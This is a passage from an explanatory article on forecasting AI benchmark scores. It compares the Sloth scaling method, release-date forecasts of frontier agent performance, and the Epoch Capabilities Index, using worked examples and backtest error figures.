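An untrained model has no scores, so a forecaster can't calculate its factors. If the developer has already trained smaller models in the same family, the forecaster can estimate the factors with the second equation. The forecaster fits each factor's line to the smaller models, extends it to the planned compute, and puts the estimated factors into the sigmoid for the target test.

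This brings back the main difficulty of scaling laws, which is having enough models from one recipe. Ruan and colleagues found that forecasting from compute within a single family usually takes at least five models. Many families have only three to five. Even with at least five, the forecasts are unreliable. For the Qwen1.5 and OPT families, they were accurate on one task and wrong on another.

### Sloth: learning the slope from other families

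Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduce the number of models needed by assuming that all families improve with scale at the same rate. Each family has its own starting level, which a single small model is enough to estimate. For each skill, their formula is

skill = α_f + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N × log D)

Here α_f is the family's efficiency, which covers data quality, post-training and everything else specific to the developer. The three β values are the same for every family. Model size N and training tokens D are separate terms, so two models with the same compute can have different skills. As in the observational method, each benchmark score is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of a few skills.

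Suppose that in every model family, making a model ten times larger adds 1.5 to the logit of its score on some test. A new family's 7-billion-parameter model scores 30%, a logit of −0.85. The forecast for the family's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on the same amount of text, is a logit of 0.65, or 66%. If the small model had scored 50%, the forecast would be 82%.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 model families. They held out all but the smallest model in one family at a time and predicted the scores of the larger ones. Sloth often had lower errors than curves based on compute alone, including one like Owen's and one that predicted the main factors from compute. It matched or beat a version that fitted each benchmark separately, so sharing a few skills across benchmarks did not reduce accuracy.

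They also predicted Llama 3 70B's score on HumanEval without using any of that model's results. They estimated its skills from its size, training data and family, then converted them to a score with a curve fitted to other models. They report "decent accuracy" for the forecast. This fully combines the two methods, since it uses scale to predict the skills and other models' benchmark results to predict the score.

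When the researchers used three skills, they named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mostly on model size, while knowledge depended on both model size and the amount of training text. Instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following but had mixed effects on reasoning and knowledge.

Some of the training recommendations from Sloth look doubtful. For a budget of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the recommended model for the best instruction following has 0.72 billion parameters and trains on 7.8 trillion tokens. That is nearly 11,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues. The two rules have different goals, but the data also have a weakness. Because Sloth gives every model family its own starting level, it can estimate the effect of more text only from families whose models trained on different amounts. Many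 developers, including Meta with Llama 2, train every size on the same amount.

Sloth usually needs scores from at least one model in a new family to predict how the family's other models will do. A version that uses the same starting level for all families did nearly as well on some benchmarks. But a developer who changes the training recipe for a new generation would have to train and test a small model first.

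### Forecasting leading models from their release date

Developers usually don't publish N or D for the strongest models, and a forecaster can't test a small model from a family that doesn't exist yet. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) therefore also tried using the release date as an input, as a proxy for both growth in compute and improvements in methods.

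They compared six ways of forecasting. Two use a sigmoid to predict the score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predict a measure of general ability and then convert it to a score. That measure is either the main factor from Ruan and colleagues or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. For compute, they used Owen's scaled compute, which adjusts for an inefficient split between parameters and text.

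The forecasts were for frontier models, those that scored higher than every model released earlier or trained with less compute. In the two-step versions, the researchers predicted ability with a straight line fitted to the frontier models, then converted ability into a score with a sigmoid fitted to all models.

For the backtest, they divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and predicted the one after it, and so on. The targets were six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH Level 5. These are the root mean squared errors for frontier models, in points:

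| Input | Straight to score | Through Elo | Through the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Adding a measure of ability improved forecasts based on release date. When forecasts were based on compute, using the main factor as that measure helped slightly, but using Elo made the forecasts much worse.

The result for release dates applies only to frontier models. In a separate test on all the models, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores directly from each measure. The error was 6.8 points for the main factor, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. Release date is a weak predictor of an ordinary model's score because developers release small and large models in the same month.

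The ranking of the six methods is uncertain because there were few frontier models and some of the forecast periods lasted only two months. An error of 8 or 9 points over such short periods is also a poor guide to the error over a year or more.

### How the forecasts for agents turned out

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast agents' scores for January 2026. They predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then predicted scores from those ratings. They used Elo because almost every leading model had a rating.

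An agent's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that goes into the tools, prompts and software around the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public system that used it. The researchers therefore made one forecast for weak elicitation, using only their own set-up, and one for strong elicitation, which included the best public results.

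| Benchmark | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | No forecast |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 equals the expert baseline. The forecast for that benchmark used the scores of only eight models.

On SWE-bench Verified, the weak forecast was more than 20 points too low. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% in September 2025 with only a command line and a file-editing tool. Pimpale and colleagues limited each attempt to 50 messages, but that difference is unlikely to explain the gap. The strong forecast of 87% was closer, about 6 points above the 80.9% that Claude Opus 4.5 reached in November 2025.

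Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low because they didn't account for reasoning models, which use much more computation while answering. They fitted their curves mostly to older models that had improved through more pretraining. This may have affected the strong forecast less because the best public systems already used extra computation.

They also forecast when scores would reach a given level. With strong elicitation, they expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For the expert baseline on RE-Bench, the central forecast was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to plan around.

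### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ability measured from a fixed set of tests stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, avoids this by putting 41 benchmarks of very different difficulty on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which resembles item response theory, a way of comparing students who took different exams. The formula is

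score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This is close to the simplest form of matrix completion, except that the slope can vary between benchmarks.

If some models have taken two tests, their scores can be used to compare models that have each taken only one. Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 4. An old model scores 50% on A and hasn't taken B. A newer model scores 88% on A and 12% on B, and the newest scores 88% on B and hasn't taken A. From the old model to the newer one, the score on A rises by about 2 on the logit scale, which is 0.5 units of capability when divided by the slope. From the newer model to the newest, the score on B rises by about 4, or 1 unit. The newest model is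 therefore about 1.5 units above the old one.

Only differences in capability matter, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses larger numbers. According to *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium setting) at 150.

The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units per year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit doesn't use dates or compute, so the steady rise isn't built into the method.

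A forecaster can predict a benchmark score by extending the capability trend and putting the result into that benchmark's curve. Suppose a hard test has a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 4 (both invented). GPT-5 would score 3%, and a frontier model one year later would have a capability of 3.20 and score 23%. That forecast would be 17% at the lower end of the growth estimate and 33% at the upper end.

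The benchmark's curve is often uncertain too. When few models do well on a new benchmark, nearly all its scores lie on the flat lower part of the sigmoid. The researchers think this leads them to somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would make forecasts for those benchmarks too low.

A single capability number also doesn't capture specialization. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photo was taken. Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench.

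A combined measure of capability can still be more useful than a single benchmark for predicting METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. The combined measure explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

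The researchers backtested the frontier trend by extending it from September 2024, a deliberately difficult starting point. The extended trend slightly underestimated progress over the next year, probably because reasoning models appeared just after that September. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the growth rate to 0.42 units per year and made the underestimate larger.

That backtest tested forecasts of capability, not of scores on individual benchmarks. For individual scores, the paper measures error by cross-validation, repeatedly hiding a random tenth of the data and predicting it from the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 points. The hidden scores came from the same period as the others, so a forecast of next year's scores could easily be worse.
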